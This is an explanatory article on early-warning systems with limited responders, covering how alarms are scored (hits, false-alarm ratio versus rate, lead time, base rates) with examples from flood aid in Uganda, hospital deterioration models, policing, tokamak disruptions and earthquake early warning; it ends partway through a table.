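# Early warning with limited responders: trading lead time against false alarms

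## What a forecast-driven response system is and how it is scored

A forecast-driven response system sends people or equipment to a place before harm happens, because a forecast gives a high chance of harm there. For example, aid agencies hand out water-purification tablets ahead of a flood, hospital teams visit patients who are likely to collapse, and police patrol streets where they expect violence. An earlier alarm gives responders more time to act but usually brings more false alarms. There are few responders, and a crew sent out on a false alarm is unavailable for a real one until it has travelled, worked, returned and recovered.

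### From forecast to effect

The *event* is the harmful occurrence that the system is meant to forecast and then prevent or soften. Operators choose a *threshold*, which is a forecast probability or score, and the system raises an *alarm*, or call for a response, when a forecast reaches it. Someone then dispatches a crew, which arrives and does work that may change the outcome. All of these steps have to fit within the *lead time*, which is the time from the alarm to the start of the event.

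The Uganda Red Cross built such a chain for river floods in the north-east of the country, with money that the German Red Cross had set aside. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) explains how the team chose its threshold. Every day, a global river model simulates the coming weeks 51 times, and the share of runs in which the river passes a danger level gives the probability of a flood. The team tried thresholds of 30%, 50% and 70%. After an alarm, volunteers need four days to distribute jerry cans, soap and chlorine tablets, four days to dig drainage trenches around homes, and seven to move food into storage on high ground. Each of these times is a *required lead*, the shortest lead time that still lets a responder travel, act and make a difference. An alarm five days ahead therefore leaves enough time to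 dig the trenches but not to move the food. In November 2015 a forecast reached the threshold, and the local branch acted for the first time without waiting for flood reports. The region later reported flooding.

The forecast has to be good enough at the required lead time, and sometimes it isn't. In *Managing basis risks effectively*, Thompson and Gibbins (2026) describe the opportunity to act as a window between the minimum time an action needs and the longest lead time at which people still have confidence in the forecast. Until recently, they write, tropical cyclones mostly had no such window, because by the time forecasters were confident, aid agencies no longer had time to get anything done.

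*Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* describes how hospitals separate detection from response. The "afferent limb" detects patients at risk, and the "efferent limb", often a rapid response team, goes to the bedside. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran only the detection half for 90 days in the paediatric intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Every 30 minutes their model, P-WIN, recalculated each patient's risk of a crisis such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned intubation. They set the required lead time at one hour. For the crises that P-WIN caught, the first alarm typically came about 15 hours ahead. No clinician saw the alarms, so the trial measured the quality of the forecast but not the response or its results.

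In policing, the forecast is often just the record of past violence. The trial in *Fifteen Minutes per Day Keeps the Violence Away* started with 28 violent census areas and dropped the bottom seven because there were too few patrols, so the supply of officers in effect set the threshold. On each of 90 days, the trial randomly chose seven of the remaining 21 areas to receive at least 15 minutes of foot patrol between 2 p.m. and midnight. A forecast like this covers a whole shift, so it has no moment of alarm and therefore no lead time in the strict sense.

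Any link in a forecast-driven response system can fail, and scoring only the forecast would miss failures in warning or evacuation. In the Nepal floods of 26 August 2026, which left 987 people dead and 3,916 missing by early September, the official text alerts arrived late, only in Nepali, and without location-specific guidance, according to PreventionWeb's *During Nepal floods, decentralized, community-based warning saved lives* (2026). The government's hydrology department can forecast floods and issue warnings, but it cannot order an evacuation, and no law requires one when a flood is forecast.

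### Waiting periods

*Cooldown* is the period after a response when a crew can't be sent out again. The crew may need this time to rest, clean its equipment or restock. The *busy time* of a dispatch is the total time the crew spends on travel out, work on site, travel back and cooldown.

*Action lifetime* is how long a completed action keeps protecting a site. The Ugandan team put it at about 90 days for drainage trenches and 30 days for the chlorine tablets. Repeating an action during that time is pointless, and the team's rule never does so. The volunteers are free much sooner, so a planner who booked them for the full 90 days would badly underestimate how many villages they could serve. Criminologists use a similar concept, residual deterrence, for the effect of a patrol that persists after the officers have left. It is one of the subjects of *Effects of One-a-Day Foot Patrols on Hot Spots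 of Serious Violence* (Basford, Sims and colleagues, 2021), which tested a single daily patrol of 15 to 20 minutes in 20 small hot spots in Southend-on-Sea, England.

A *silencing period* is a set time after an alarm during which the software suppresses further alarms for the same case. Clinical researchers call it a refractory period. P-WIN used a period of 12 hours, and an earlier study of the same model, *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, compared periods of 0, 12 and 24 hours on past records. Silencing spares staff repeat alarms about one child, but if a nurse answers the alarm, finds the child stable and leaves, the child can get worse for the rest of the 12 hours without setting off another alarm.

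### Hits, misses and false alarms

Scoring begins with a count of four outcomes. A *hit* is an event that an alarm preceded, a *miss* is an event without an alarm, a *false alarm* is an alarm that no event followed, and a *correct negative* is an occasion with neither. The textbook case is a set of tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley began issuing in March 1884, twice a day, for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the counts:

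| | Tornado came | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

*Recall* is the share of events that an alarm preceded, which is 28 of 51, or 55%. Meteorologists call it probability of detection, and doctors call it sensitivity. The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of alarms that no event followed, which is 72 of 100, or 72%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of occasions without a tornado that had an alarm, which is 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%. The false-alarm rate makes the forecasts look better, but a crew that responded to every alarm would have found no tornado on 72 of its 100 trips.

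The false-alarm ratio and the false-alarm rate differ this much because tornadoes are rare. They are closer in CAWCR's made-up year of rain forecasts, where it rains on 105 of 365 days, the false-alarm ratio is 32% and the false-alarm rate per dry day is 15%. Rarity also makes plain accuracy useless as a score. Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that never predicting a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

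Specialists also confuse the two terms, partly because both are abbreviated as FAR. The National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* warns about this under both entries. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) is a correction that its authors published after making the mistake themselves. They then surveyed the journals of the American Meteorological Society from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 articles using the terms departed from the accepted definitions. "False-alarm rate" can also mean false alarms per unit of time, such as twelve a day. This meaning is the most useful for planning crews, since each false alarm may need one.

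Aid agencies say they have *acted in vain* when they act on a forecast and the event does not happen. If every alarm leads to action, the share of actions in vain equals the false-alarm ratio, and Coughlan de Perez and colleagues calculate it that way. Thompson and Gibbins dislike the phrase "false alarm" because it suggests that someone made a mistake. They argue that if an agency acts whenever the forecast chance of a flood reaches 75%, and the forecast is perfectly calibrated, one action in four will be in vain even though the system is working as designed.

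### Why rare events make most alarms false

The *base rate* is how often the event happens when nobody intervenes. If a service prevents events, its own records understate this rate, because the prevented events never appear in them.

Take 10,000 patient-days and a base rate of 1%. Events occur on 100 of those days, and a system with 90% recall catches 90 of them. The other 9,900 days pass without an event. If the system alarms on 5% of these, it produces 495 false alarms. That makes 585 alarms, of which 90 are right, or about 15%. In general:

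share of alarms that are right = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate per non-event × (1 − base rate))

Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, use this formula to criticise how hospitals choose their warning scores. Patients on general wards deteriorate at a rate of about 0.02 per patient-day. At that base rate, if a score has 99% recall and alarms on 1% of non-events, two in three of its alarms are correct. If it alarms on 4% of non-events instead, a difference that looks trivial in a table of results, only one in three is correct. They also describe an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV. The test caught nearly every infection and gave a false positive in only 0.5% of healthy people. But only about 2 in 10,000 women like her were infected, so her chance of having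 the virus was still around 4%.

Results from real wards are much the same. In Philadelphia, P-WIN caught 73% of the crises, and 4% of its alarms were right. The unit's staff, who name the patients they are worried about at a meeting every 12 hours, caught 23%, and 10% of their warnings were right, though they were watching for a wider range of trouble than the model covered. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* examined the effect, on a 24-bed ward for frail older patients, of adding a rule that raises an alarm when any single vital sign is extreme. Every ten days, the rule would catch about one more event and raise roughly 14 more alarms, 13 of them false.

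Whether 13 wasted alarms are too many depends on how much work it takes to answer each one. Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that a hospital can accept alarms that are wrong more often than right, because the bedside check is brief and the condition can be fatal. The same false-alarm ratio is much harder to accept when every alarm occupies a crew for most of a shift.

### An example with two crews

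This example uses an invented service, with invented numbers, that has two crews on duty around the clock. Its area has four events a day on average. One dispatch takes a crew 6 hours: 1 hour to travel out, 2 on site, 1 to travel back and 2 of cooldown. The required lead is 2 hours, enough for the journey and the first hour of work. Nobody can tell a false alarm from a true one before going, so both kinds use the full 6 hours. An alarm raised while both crews are busy is lost, because the service keeps no waiting list.

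The managers can choose between three alarm settings:

| Setting | Recall | Share of hits with at least 2 hours' lead | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 95% | 12 |
| Middle | 75% | 80% | 4 |
| Late | 60% | 50% | 1 |

The Early setting raises an alarm before 3.6 of the four daily events and adds 12 false alarms, for a total of 15.6 alarms a day. The Middle setting produces 7 a day and the Late setting 3.4. These figures count all alarms, whether or not a crew is free to respond.

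Settings can be scored on five measures, which do not all rank the same setting best. *Success rate* is the number of events prevented divided by either all events, which shows how much of the harm the service prevents, or all dispatches, which shows how often a trip is worth making. *False alarms* count against a setting, as a ratio or as a number per day. *Lead time* is scored mainly by the share of alarms that meet the required lead, since the average can be long enough even when many alarms come too late to use. *Utilisation* is the share of available crew time spent busy, and wasted trips raise it as much as useful ones. *Cost-effectiveness* compares what the service spends with the harm it prevents.

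The spending includes the cost of staying ready to respond. In Turkana, Kenya, an eight-person team from the International Rescue Committee spent six months registering 1,300 households for cash payments and watching the official drought and flood forecasts. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) reports that the forecasts never reached the threshold, so no household received any money. The programme cost about $112,000 even though it had no false alarms.

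## Deciding what counts as a hit, a false alarm and a lead time

Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts were fairly easy to score because each one covered a set region for a set period and was either right or wrong. Most modern systems update their forecasts every few seconds, minutes or days and can raise several alarms before a single event. Analysts then have to decide which of those alarms were hits, which were false, and how much warning they gave, and different decisions can lead to very different scores for the same system.

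### Time steps or whole events

An analyst can score every time step or every event. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, did both with recordings of people using driving assistance, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Their event was the driver taking back control, which raises the same scoring problems as a harmful event would. Every half second, their models used the last five seconds of data to estimate whether the driver would take over within the next three. About six successive estimates therefore covered each takeover. Scoring by time step counts these as separate successes or failures, even though they mostly succeed or fail together.

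To score whole events, Wang and colleagues compared the highest estimate before each takeover with the highest estimate in each three-second block of ordinary driving. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over all thresholds. One model scored 0.48 by time step and 0.38 by event. Part of the drop comes from the scoring method rather than the model, because takeovers make up a much smaller share of the items when scoring is by event.

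Counting events requires a rule for where one event stops and the next begins, because a flickering sensor can otherwise split one event into several. Zhao (2026), in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, forecast low blood pressure in patients under general anaesthesia. An episode began when mean arterial pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for at least two minutes in a row, and Zhao joined two such spells if no more than one minute separated them. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, joined spells of ice on South Korean expressways if they were less than an hour apart, then ignored any resulting event with less than ten minutes of ice in total.

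The analyst also decides which events belong in the total. Zhao's test data contained 1,472 episodes of low pressure. Zhao excluded episodes that lacked five normal minutes beforehand, ran into a gap in the recording, or had no usable forecast in the preceding 15 minutes, which left 589. One of the best alarm settings caught 96 episodes, which is 16% of the 589 but less than 7% of the 1,472. The smaller total is a fair test of the forecast, but an anaesthetist has to deal with all 1,472 episodes.

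### The matching window and the deadline

An alarm is a hit only if an event starts within a set time afterwards. Zhao allows 15 minutes. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, 2026) allows 5, 10 or 20 trading days. Singh's events are the days on which a standard statistical test begins to flag a stock's price as accelerating too fast to be ordinary fluctuation.

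A longer window makes hits easier to get, even for worthless alarms. Suppose the two-crew service from the previous section raised its alarms at random, and an alarm counted as a hit if any event in the area followed within W hours. With four events a day at random times, the chance of a hit would be 1 − e^(−W/6), which is 39% for a 3-hour window, 63% for 6 hours and 86% for 12 hours. With the 12-hour window, random alarms would have a false-alarm ratio of only 14%. Requiring an alarm to name the right site helps, as does scoring some random alarms under the same rules for comparison.

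The other end of the window is a deadline, after which an alarm is too late to use. In *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026) set the deadline at 40 milliseconds before the disruption. A tokamak is a fusion machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field, and a disruption is a sudden failure of the plasma that can damage the machine. They chose 40 milliseconds because ITER, a large tokamak under construction, needs at least that long to activate its protective system. They count an alarm that comes 30 milliseconds before a disruption as false, and the disruption as a miss.

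They set no limit on how early an alarm can come, as long as it is in the same discharge (one run of the machine) as the disruption. This matters for one of their models, a neural network that learned only whether each discharge ended in a disruption, not when. On two of the three machines they studied, its successful alarms typically came more than a second ahead, much earlier than any other model's. But its risk score also tended to rise early in discharges that ended normally, causing false alarms. Its long lead times therefore came partly from alarming early whether or not a disruption followed.

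Lead time also depends on how the start of the event is defined. Wang and colleagues timed each takeover from the moment the assistance switched off, but by then the driver has usually already braked, accelerated or turned the wheel, and the models' inputs included those actions. At a threshold that gave one false alarm per hour of driving, the models detected about 28% of takeovers. Wang and colleagues then removed the pedal and steering signals and counted only predictions made at least a second before the driver's first action. At the same false-alarm rate, the models detected at most 2% of takeovers, so nearly all of the apparent early warning had come from recognising takeovers already under way.

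### Repeated alarms

When a system raises three alarms before one event, an analyst can count them as one hit, or as one hit and two false alarms. Singh merges alerts for the same stock that come within five days of each other. Koshizuka and Yaguchi count one alarm per disruption as a hit and the rest as false. Under Zhao's rule, an alarm that stays on can match only one episode and must switch off and on again before it can match another. Without this rule, an alarm that was always on would count as a hit for every episode in the operation.

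Zhao's false-alarm rate excludes alarms that went off during an episode or repeated an earlier alarm, so it can be much lower than the total alarm rate. At the setting that caught 96 episodes, the alarm went off 0.45 times an hour, and Zhao reports 0.23 false alarms an hour. Hits made up about 0.06 of the rest, and the excluded alarms made up the other 0.16. A cruder method, which assumed that blood pressure would stay where it was, had just 0.03 false alarms an hour, but it went off 0.46 times an hour and caught less than 2% of the episodes. Almost all of its alarms went off when blood pressure was already low. Estimating how often alarms will interrupt staff therefore requires the total number of alarms.

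Some systems filter out brief signals before they become alarms. Yi and Seo tried a rule that required the forecast to exceed the threshold at two checks in a row. It caught 55% of icing events with 1.47 false alarms per weather station per day, while a single-check rule caught 70% with 2.14. Since the second check also lowered recall, a higher threshold might have reduced false alarms just as much.

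The scoring rule should match what happens in practice. The analyst should count a second alarm separately if it sends a second crew, but merge it with the first if the dispatcher would ignore it because a crew is already on the way.

### The unit of the false-alarm count

False-alarm rates are hard to compare because nearly every field has its own unit. Singh counts false alerts per stock per year. At a rate of one per year, an analyst watching all 350 stocks in the study would get more than one false alert every trading day. Yi and Seo report 3.57 false alarms per station per day for six-hour forecasts that catch 80% of icing events, which would be about 430 a day across their 121 stations. But they appear to count each check above the threshold separately, so one cold night at one station could produce several false alarms, and a road crew would make far fewer than 430 trips a day.

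Koshizuka and Yaguchi count false alarms per 24 hours of normal operation. This includes only time with plasma, so 24 hours take far longer than a day to accumulate. They aimed for alarms in about 1% of normal discharges. That is about 126 alarms per 24 hours on EAST, a Chinese tokamak with discharges of several seconds, and about 1,300 on Alcator C-Mod, an American tokamak whose discharges in the data last less than a second.

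The count can also leave out hours. Zhao includes only the time with enough recent data to make a forecast. To plan crews, a manager needs the number of false alarms per calendar day over the whole area, after merging any that would not lead to another crew being sent.

### One log under two sets of rules

Suppose one district in the two-crew service's area has events at 05:00, 14:00 and 22:00 on one day, and the system raises five alarms. Under the loose rules, an alarm is a hit if an event follows within six hours, and alarms less than an hour apart count as one. Under the strict rules, an alarm has to come two to four hours before an event, because the service requires two hours' lead and the crew would already be back at base after four. Each event can match only one alarm, and every other alarm is false.

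| Alarm | Next event | Lead | Loose rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:30 | 05:00 | 3 h 30 min | Hit | Hit |
| 02:15 | 05:00 | 2 h 45 min | Merged with 01:30 | False (repeat) |
| 06:00 | 14:00 | 8 h | False | False |
| 13:15 | 14:00 | 45 min | Hit | False (too late) |
| 16:45 | 22:00 | 5 h 15 min | Hit | False (too early) |

The scores hardly look like they describe the same day:

| Measure | Loose rules | Strict rules |
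|---|---|---|
| Recall | 3 of 3 events | 1 of 3 events |
| False-alarm ratio | 1 of 4 alarms (25%) | 4 of 5 alarms (80%) |
| Average lead of hits | 3 h 10 min | 3 h 30 min |

A sensible dispatcher would have ignored the 02:15 alarm and sent a crew to the other four. Only the first of those trips would have had a crew at work when the event began, so the other three would have been wasted. The loose rules leave out two of these wasted trips, and the strict rules count an extra one for the 02:15 alarm.

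### Why average lead time misleads

Under the strict rules, the system caught one event instead of three, but its average lead time rose by 20 minutes. Only detected events have a lead time, so a system's average improves when it misses events that it would have caught late. If the service switched off the 13:15 alarm, its average under the loose rules would rise from 3 hours 10 minutes to more than 4 hours 20 minutes, even though nobody would be safer.

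The same thing happens with real forecasts. With a five-day window, one of Singh's models, a logistic regression, typically gave 4.5 days of warning and caught 15% of onsets, with 1.17 false alerts per stock per year. A model built from decision trees gave less warning, 3.6 days, but caught more onsets, 17.5%, with fewer false alerts, 0.94 per stock per year.

Lead times can mislead even when recall is the same. Yi and Seo compared several ways of forecasting ice three hours ahead, each set to catch about 80% of events:

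| Information used | Median lead | False alarms per station per day |
|---|---|---|
| Road temperature only | 157 min | 15.69 |
| Road temperature, humidity and recent conditions | 151 min | 3.96 |
| The same, plus weather in the surrounding area | 128 min | 1.50 |

The bare thermometer is the best of the three if judged by lead time alone. This is probably because Yi and Seo measure lead time from the first alarm, and a system that alarms very often will sometimes do so long before ice forms, by luck.

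A better measure is *recall at a required lead*, which is the share of all events that had an alarm at least that far ahead:

recall at a required lead = recall × share of hits with enough lead

Missed events stay in the total, so dropping a late alarm can't improve the score. For the two-crew service, which needs 2 hours' lead, the Early setting scores 90% × 95%, or about 86%, the Middle setting 60% and the Late setting 30%. With four events a day, the three settings give usable warning of 3.4, 2.4 and 1.2 events respectively, if a crew is free. The Late setting's ordinary recall is 60%, twice its score, so recall alone overstates its usefulness.

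Wang and colleagues report this measure for takeovers. Their test drives contained 217 takeovers, and they set the threshold to give one false alarm per hour of driving:

| Required lead | Share of takeovers caught |
|---|---|
| None | 28.1% |
| At least 1 second | 27.7% |
| At least 2 seconds | 24.0% |
| At least 3 seconds | 12.4% |

The median lead was 3.0 seconds, the longest the test could record, but only about one takeover in eight came with that much warning. The median excludes the 72% of takeovers that the model missed, and many of the leads it includes must have been just under three seconds. A second model had the same median but caught fewer takeovers at least two seconds ahead, 21.7% compared with 24.0% for the first.

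### The planned and the actual number of false alarms

Managers often start with a budget, such as one false alarm a week, and choose the threshold that meets it on past data, but the number of false alarms can be quite different once the system is running. Singh set budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 false alerts per stock per year, chose thresholds on one stretch of data, and applied them unchanged to later periods. The table compares two versions of the tree-based model with a ten-day window, one trained on all the available data and the other on a small sample in which days shortly before an onset were far more common.

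| Budget | Small sample: actual false alerts | Small sample: onsets caught | All data: actual false alerts | All data: onsets caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% | 1.16 | 15.3% |
| 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% | 1.51 | 25.1% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% | 1.84 | 40.5% |

Comparing the two versions at equal budgets would have led to the wrong choice. At a budget of 0.5 false alerts, the version that learned from all the data caught 15.3% of onsets and the other caught 11.5%, but the first actually produced 1.16 false alerts, more than twice its budget. The other version caught 24.1% of onsets when it produced 1.03. Singh's thresholds missed their budgets because the models' scores were distributed differently in the later data. Zhao's setting came closer, producing 0.23 false alarms an hour on a budget of 0.25.

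Thresholds are especially unreliable when they are set on little data. Koshizuka and Yaguchi trained the same model three times for DIII-D, an American tokamak, changing only the random starting values. They then fixed each threshold in advance, using fewer than 1,200 discharges. The three versions scored 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines timely recall with the share of alarms that were right, so a manager who had seen only the best score would have expected far too much. The versions differed much less in how well they ranked dangerous discharges above safe ones, which doesn't depend on the thresholds. Their scores on that measure ranged from 0.77 to 0.87.

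### How the Uganda Red Cross counted floods

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues based their scoring rules on the aid work. The Red Cross's preparations protect people for at least 30 days, so they still work if a flood arrives a little late. If the forecast is for 12 June and the river floods on 17 June, day-by-day scoring would record a false alarm and a miss, but Coughlan de Perez and colleagues record a hit because the chlorine tablets are still in people's homes. They count an action as in vain only if no flood comes while its protection lasts. Under their rule against repeats, a week of forecasts above the threshold leads to one action and counts once.

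They also needed to know how often the Red Cross would accept acting in vain. In workshops, disaster managers discussed the costs of acting successfully, failing to act and acting in vain, then estimated how many times out of ten they could accept acting in vain. They settled on about half the time for the water, drainage and food storage work. About a quarter of the managers wouldn't accept a single evacuation in vain, because of the political and reputational damage, so the team dropped evacuation from the plan. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues point out that people often answer "50%" when they mean that they don't know, so the limit of half the time may be less firm than it looks.

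The team next had to define a flood in an area with only one river gauge and no flood model of its own. They compared simulated river levels for 2009 to 2014 with eight floods in aid records and 13 newspaper reports, and set the danger level at the 95th percentile of flows. With a cut-off below the 93rd percentile, some years without any reported disaster counted as flood years, and with one above the 99th, very few years did.

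The team then compared the forecasts with 2,014 days of readings from the gauge. The record had too few floods to tell whether a forecast of 50% meant a 50% chance, and the margin of error ran from almost 0 to almost 100%. So they estimated the risk of choosing a bad threshold instead. They cut the record into 60-day blocks, drew blocks at random to build 10,000 alternative records, and calculated the share of actions taken in vain in each. These calculations assumed four days' warning and an action lifetime of 30 days.

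| Forecast probability that triggers action | Alternative records with more than half of actions in vain |
|---|---|
| 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 70% | 18% |

All three thresholds would therefore probably stay within the Red Cross's limit, with roughly a one-in-five chance of exceeding it. Raising the threshold from 30% to 70% made surprisingly little difference.

Coughlan de Perez and colleagues attribute part of this success to the long action lifetimes. The same forecasts would do worse for a boat crew that could stand by for only a day, because many alerts followed by late floods would then count as false alarms. The team also judged the thresholds only by the share of actions taken in vain, which doesn't account for missed floods. A 70% threshold can't trigger more often than a 30% one and may miss more floods. A hit means only that a flood came while the tablets or trenches would still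 have been useful, not that the aid worked.

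## How much accuracy an earlier warning costs

The Ugandan team's calculations all assumed four days' warning. A team that wants more days usually has to act in vain more often. First, forecasts are less accurate further ahead, because small errors in today's measurements grow and the event may depend on things that haven't happened yet. Second, even after trouble has begun, the first few abnormal readings look much like ordinary noise, so a system that waits for more of them makes fewer mistakes but raises its alarm later. The first problem mostly affects flood agencies, and the second mostly affects hospital monitoring.

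### Forecasting further ahead

A large coastal city may need two or three days to evacuate before a hurricane, and that far ahead nobody can be sure where the storm will come ashore. In a 2008 study, *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, Eva Regnier built a statistical model of storm movement from the recorded tracks of past Atlantic hurricanes. She found that if officials want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms at the lead times evacuations typically need.

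Officials can reduce that figure by accepting more missed hurricanes or by deciding later. A later forecast is better because the storm is closer and fewer tracks remain possible, but officials can wait for it only if the city can empty faster. Regnier estimated that if major population centres could decide 48 hours ahead instead of 72, they would together save hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs.

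### Waiting for more evidence

Statisticians have studied the second problem since the 1950s, originally to help factories notice when a machine had started making bad parts. A monitor takes regular readings, and their pattern changes when trouble begins at some unknown moment. The monitor should detect the change quickly without raising too many false alarms beforehand.

In *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), E. S. Page proposed raising an alarm when a running score reaches a fixed threshold. For each new reading, the system calculates how many times more probable that reading would be if trouble had begun than if everything were normal, and adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to the score. Suspicious readings raise the score, and readings that look normal lower it. The score can't fall below zero, so a long quiet spell can't hide later trouble.

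The *information per observation*, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount that one reading adds to the score once trouble has begun. It measures how clearly a typical reading distinguishes trouble from normal conditions. The more the readings during trouble overlap with normal ones, the less information each reading carries. At 0.5 units per observation, a typical reading multiplies the odds of trouble by about 1.65.

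In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out the shortest delay that any rule can achieve, in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, and showed that Page's rule comes close to it when false alarms are rare:

average delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) ÷ information per observation

Both times are in observations, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm appears because noise very rarely produces a long run of suspicious readings. Raising the threshold by one unit makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer but delays detection of a real problem by only a few readings.

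Suppose a pump's vibration readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a failing bearing raises their average by 1. For a bell curve, the information per observation is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations, so here it is 0.5.

| Mean readings between false alarms | Average delay, in readings |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 |
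| 100,000 | 23.0 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer always adds ln(10) ÷ 0.5, or about 4.6, readings to the delay. If the monitor takes a reading every ten minutes, going from one false alarm a week to one every ten weeks delays the alarm by about 46 more minutes. The formula gives more accurate estimates of the difference between two delays than of the delays themselves. A closer calculation for the pump gives delays of about 10.5 and 15 readings in the second and third rows, each about three fewer than the formula gives, but the difference between them is still close to 4.6.

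Each tenfold cut in false alarms delays the warning by the same amount, but the first cut avoids far more wasted trips than the next. Going from 100 false alarms a year to 10 avoids 90 wasted trips, while going from 10 to 1 avoids only nine more for the same added delay.

The two-crew service has 12 false alarms a day at its Early setting, 4 at Middle and 1 at Late. Suppose each site sends a reading every 20 minutes, and each reading carries 0.5 units of information once trouble begins. By the formula, moving from Early to Middle delays alarms by 2.2 readings, or about 44 minutes, and moving from Middle to Late adds another 55 minutes. If trouble shows up six hours before an event, the crew can probably spare the time. If it shows up three hours before, the extra delay can easily leave the crew less than the two hours of lead it needs. Some events will also start before the score reaches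 the threshold, so waiting lowers recall as well as lead time.

The formula assumes that the change is sudden and permanent, the readings are independent, the designers know what normal and troubled readings look like, and false alarms are rare. Lorden's delay is also an average for the least favourable run of readings before the change. Real monitors break most of the formula's assumptions. A patient's blood pressure this minute is close to what it was a minute ago, so ten readings carry much less than ten times the information of one. A slow decline gives little information at first, when an alarm would be most useful.

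The delay also begins when the trouble starts, so the lead time is the time left between detection and the event. If an event has no early signs, the system can't detect it in advance, however long it waits. The formula uses false alarms per unit of time, which doesn't determine the false-alarm ratio on its own because that ratio also depends on the base rate.

### Why strong shaking comes with short warnings

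Earthquake warning systems such as ShakeAlert, on the west coast of the United States, detect an earthquake after it has started and send an alert that travels faster than the damaging waves. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated the longest warnings such a system could give. They imagined a system that has no computing or transmission delays and can always determine where the earthquake is and how large it has grown. They assumed that it can't predict how large the earthquake will become, because earlier research had found that large and small earthquakes start in the same way.

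The researchers measured shaking as a percentage of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. Shaking is light at about 2% of *g* and very strong at about 20%. For a user at a given distance, they found the smallest earthquake expected to cause the chosen level of shaking there. They worked out how fast an earthquake could grow to that size, and assumed that the system would recognise it halfway through, because earthquakes tend to build up and die away in about equal times. The warning time is the time left before the arrival of the S wave, which usually brings the strong shaking.

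A user 100 km away who wants an alert for shaking of at least 2% of *g* has to wait about 4 seconds, until the system can determine that the earthquake will reach magnitude 6.7. The S wave takes about 29 seconds to cover that distance, which leaves about 25 seconds of warning. A user 65 km away who wants alerts only for shaking of at least 10% of *g* has to wait about 18 seconds, until the system can determine that a magnitude 8 is developing. By then the S wave has almost arrived.

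Minson and colleagues also modelled a case that should favour long warnings. A magnitude 8 earthquake starts off the coast of northern California, far from any big city, and breaks the San Andreas fault southwards towards San Francisco. The city's warning depends on the level of expected shaking at which its residents want an alert:

| Expected shaking that triggers an alert | Warning in San Francisco |
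|---|---|
| 2% of *g* | 48 seconds |
| 5% of *g* | 33 seconds |
| 10% of *g* | 19 seconds |
| 20% of *g* | 8 seconds |

Twenty seconds after the start, the earthquake has reached magnitude 7, but the expected shaking in San Francisco is still only about 2% of *g*. The earthquake is more likely to stop than to grow to magnitude 8 and reach the city, so residents who want a long warning have to accept alerts for many earthquakes that stop early. Those who wait for near-certainty get 8 seconds, less the time a real system would need for processing. In an example from Minson and colleagues, the system takes 2 seconds and the user needs 3 to act, so the required lead is 5 seconds.

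Real recordings support the main result. Meier, in *How "good" are real-time ground motion predictions from Earthquake Early Warning systems?*, replayed 15,553 recordings from 238 earthquakes, mostly in Japan and southern California, through two warning methods. One resembled the systems now in use. Meier gave the other the earthquake's final size and extent as soon as the first station detected it, which no real system could know that early. Even with that information, warnings were always short at the sites with the strongest shaking. Those sites are mostly close to the fault, so the waves reach them within seconds. The realistic method also underestimated moderate and strong shaking, and its errors were worst in its earliest predictions.

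Low thresholds can do better than this in very large earthquakes. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* simulated warnings for the earthquakes that struck Türkiye in February 2023. Sending alerts wherever the system expected weak or light shaking would have given 20 to 30 seconds' warning to some areas that later had strong or severe shaking. The simulated system took only 4 seconds to issue its first alert for the magnitude 7.8 earthquake, but its early estimates put both main earthquakes at only about magnitude 7, so a high threshold would have left out many places that needed a warning.

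### What a low alert threshold costs

A second study from the US Geological Survey, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019), counted the false alerts. The researchers gave their imaginary system even more information. It has the earthquake's final size and location at once, and all its alerts arrive in time. Its only source of error is that shaking varies between earthquakes of the same size and distance, typically by a factor of two either way. The researchers simulated 10 million earthquakes across California, with small ones far more common than large ones, as in nature. For each one, they compared the expected shaking with a randomly drawn actual value.

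The table shows the results for a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20% of *g*. For the last row, the study doesn't give the share of damaging earthquakes caught, but its estimate of the money saved implies about 84%.

| Chance of damaging shaking that triggers an alert | Equivalent expected shaking | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48.6% of *g* | 2% | 6% |
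| 50% | 20% of *g* | 28% | 31% |
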